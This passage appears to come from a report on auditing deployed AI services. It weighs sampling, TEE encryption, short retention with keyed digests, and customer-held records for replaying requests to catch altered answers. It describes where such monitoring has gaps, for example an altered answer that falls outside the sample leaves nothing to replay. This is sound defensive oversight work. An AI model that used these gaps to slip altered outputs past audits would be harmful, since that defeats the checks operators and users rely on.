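Sampling reduces the number of stored records most. A service with a million requests a day would hold 30 million records if it kept everything for 30 days, but 300,000 if it kept a random 1%. The logging machine should choose which requests to keep only after the answer has been sent. If an altered answer falls outside the sample, there is no record to replay. For a few high-stakes uses, such as the sorting assistant, it may be right to keep every request and tell the people concerned.

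Encryption limits who can read the sample. The logging machine can encrypt each record so that only a measured program inside a TEE can decrypt it. The program replays the request and releases a score but not the text. Investigators will sometimes need to read a flagged conversation, so the system can allow a single record to be opened if two people approve. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its engineers' search for the faults, so an operator should set up this exception before investigators need it.

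Short retention is the simplest protection. If the operator replays its sample within two days and then deletes the text, the same service holds about 20,000 records at a time. The operator can keep the scores, release numbers and digests for much longer. Ordinary digests are unsafe for short or predictable text, since anyone could compute the digests of "approve", "refer" and "reject" and see which one matched. A keyed digest avoids this because nobody can compute it without a secret key. The drawback of short retention is that the operator can't use two days of prompts to work out when a two-month-old edit began.

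Customers can also keep the text themselves, while the operator stores only the seed, the release number and a keyed digest of the full input and answer. A customer who doubts an answer sends back the prompt and the answer. The operator adds its own system prompt for that release and confirms that the digest matches, and an auditor then replays the request. With this approach the operator stores no conversations, but it can check only the answers that customers question.
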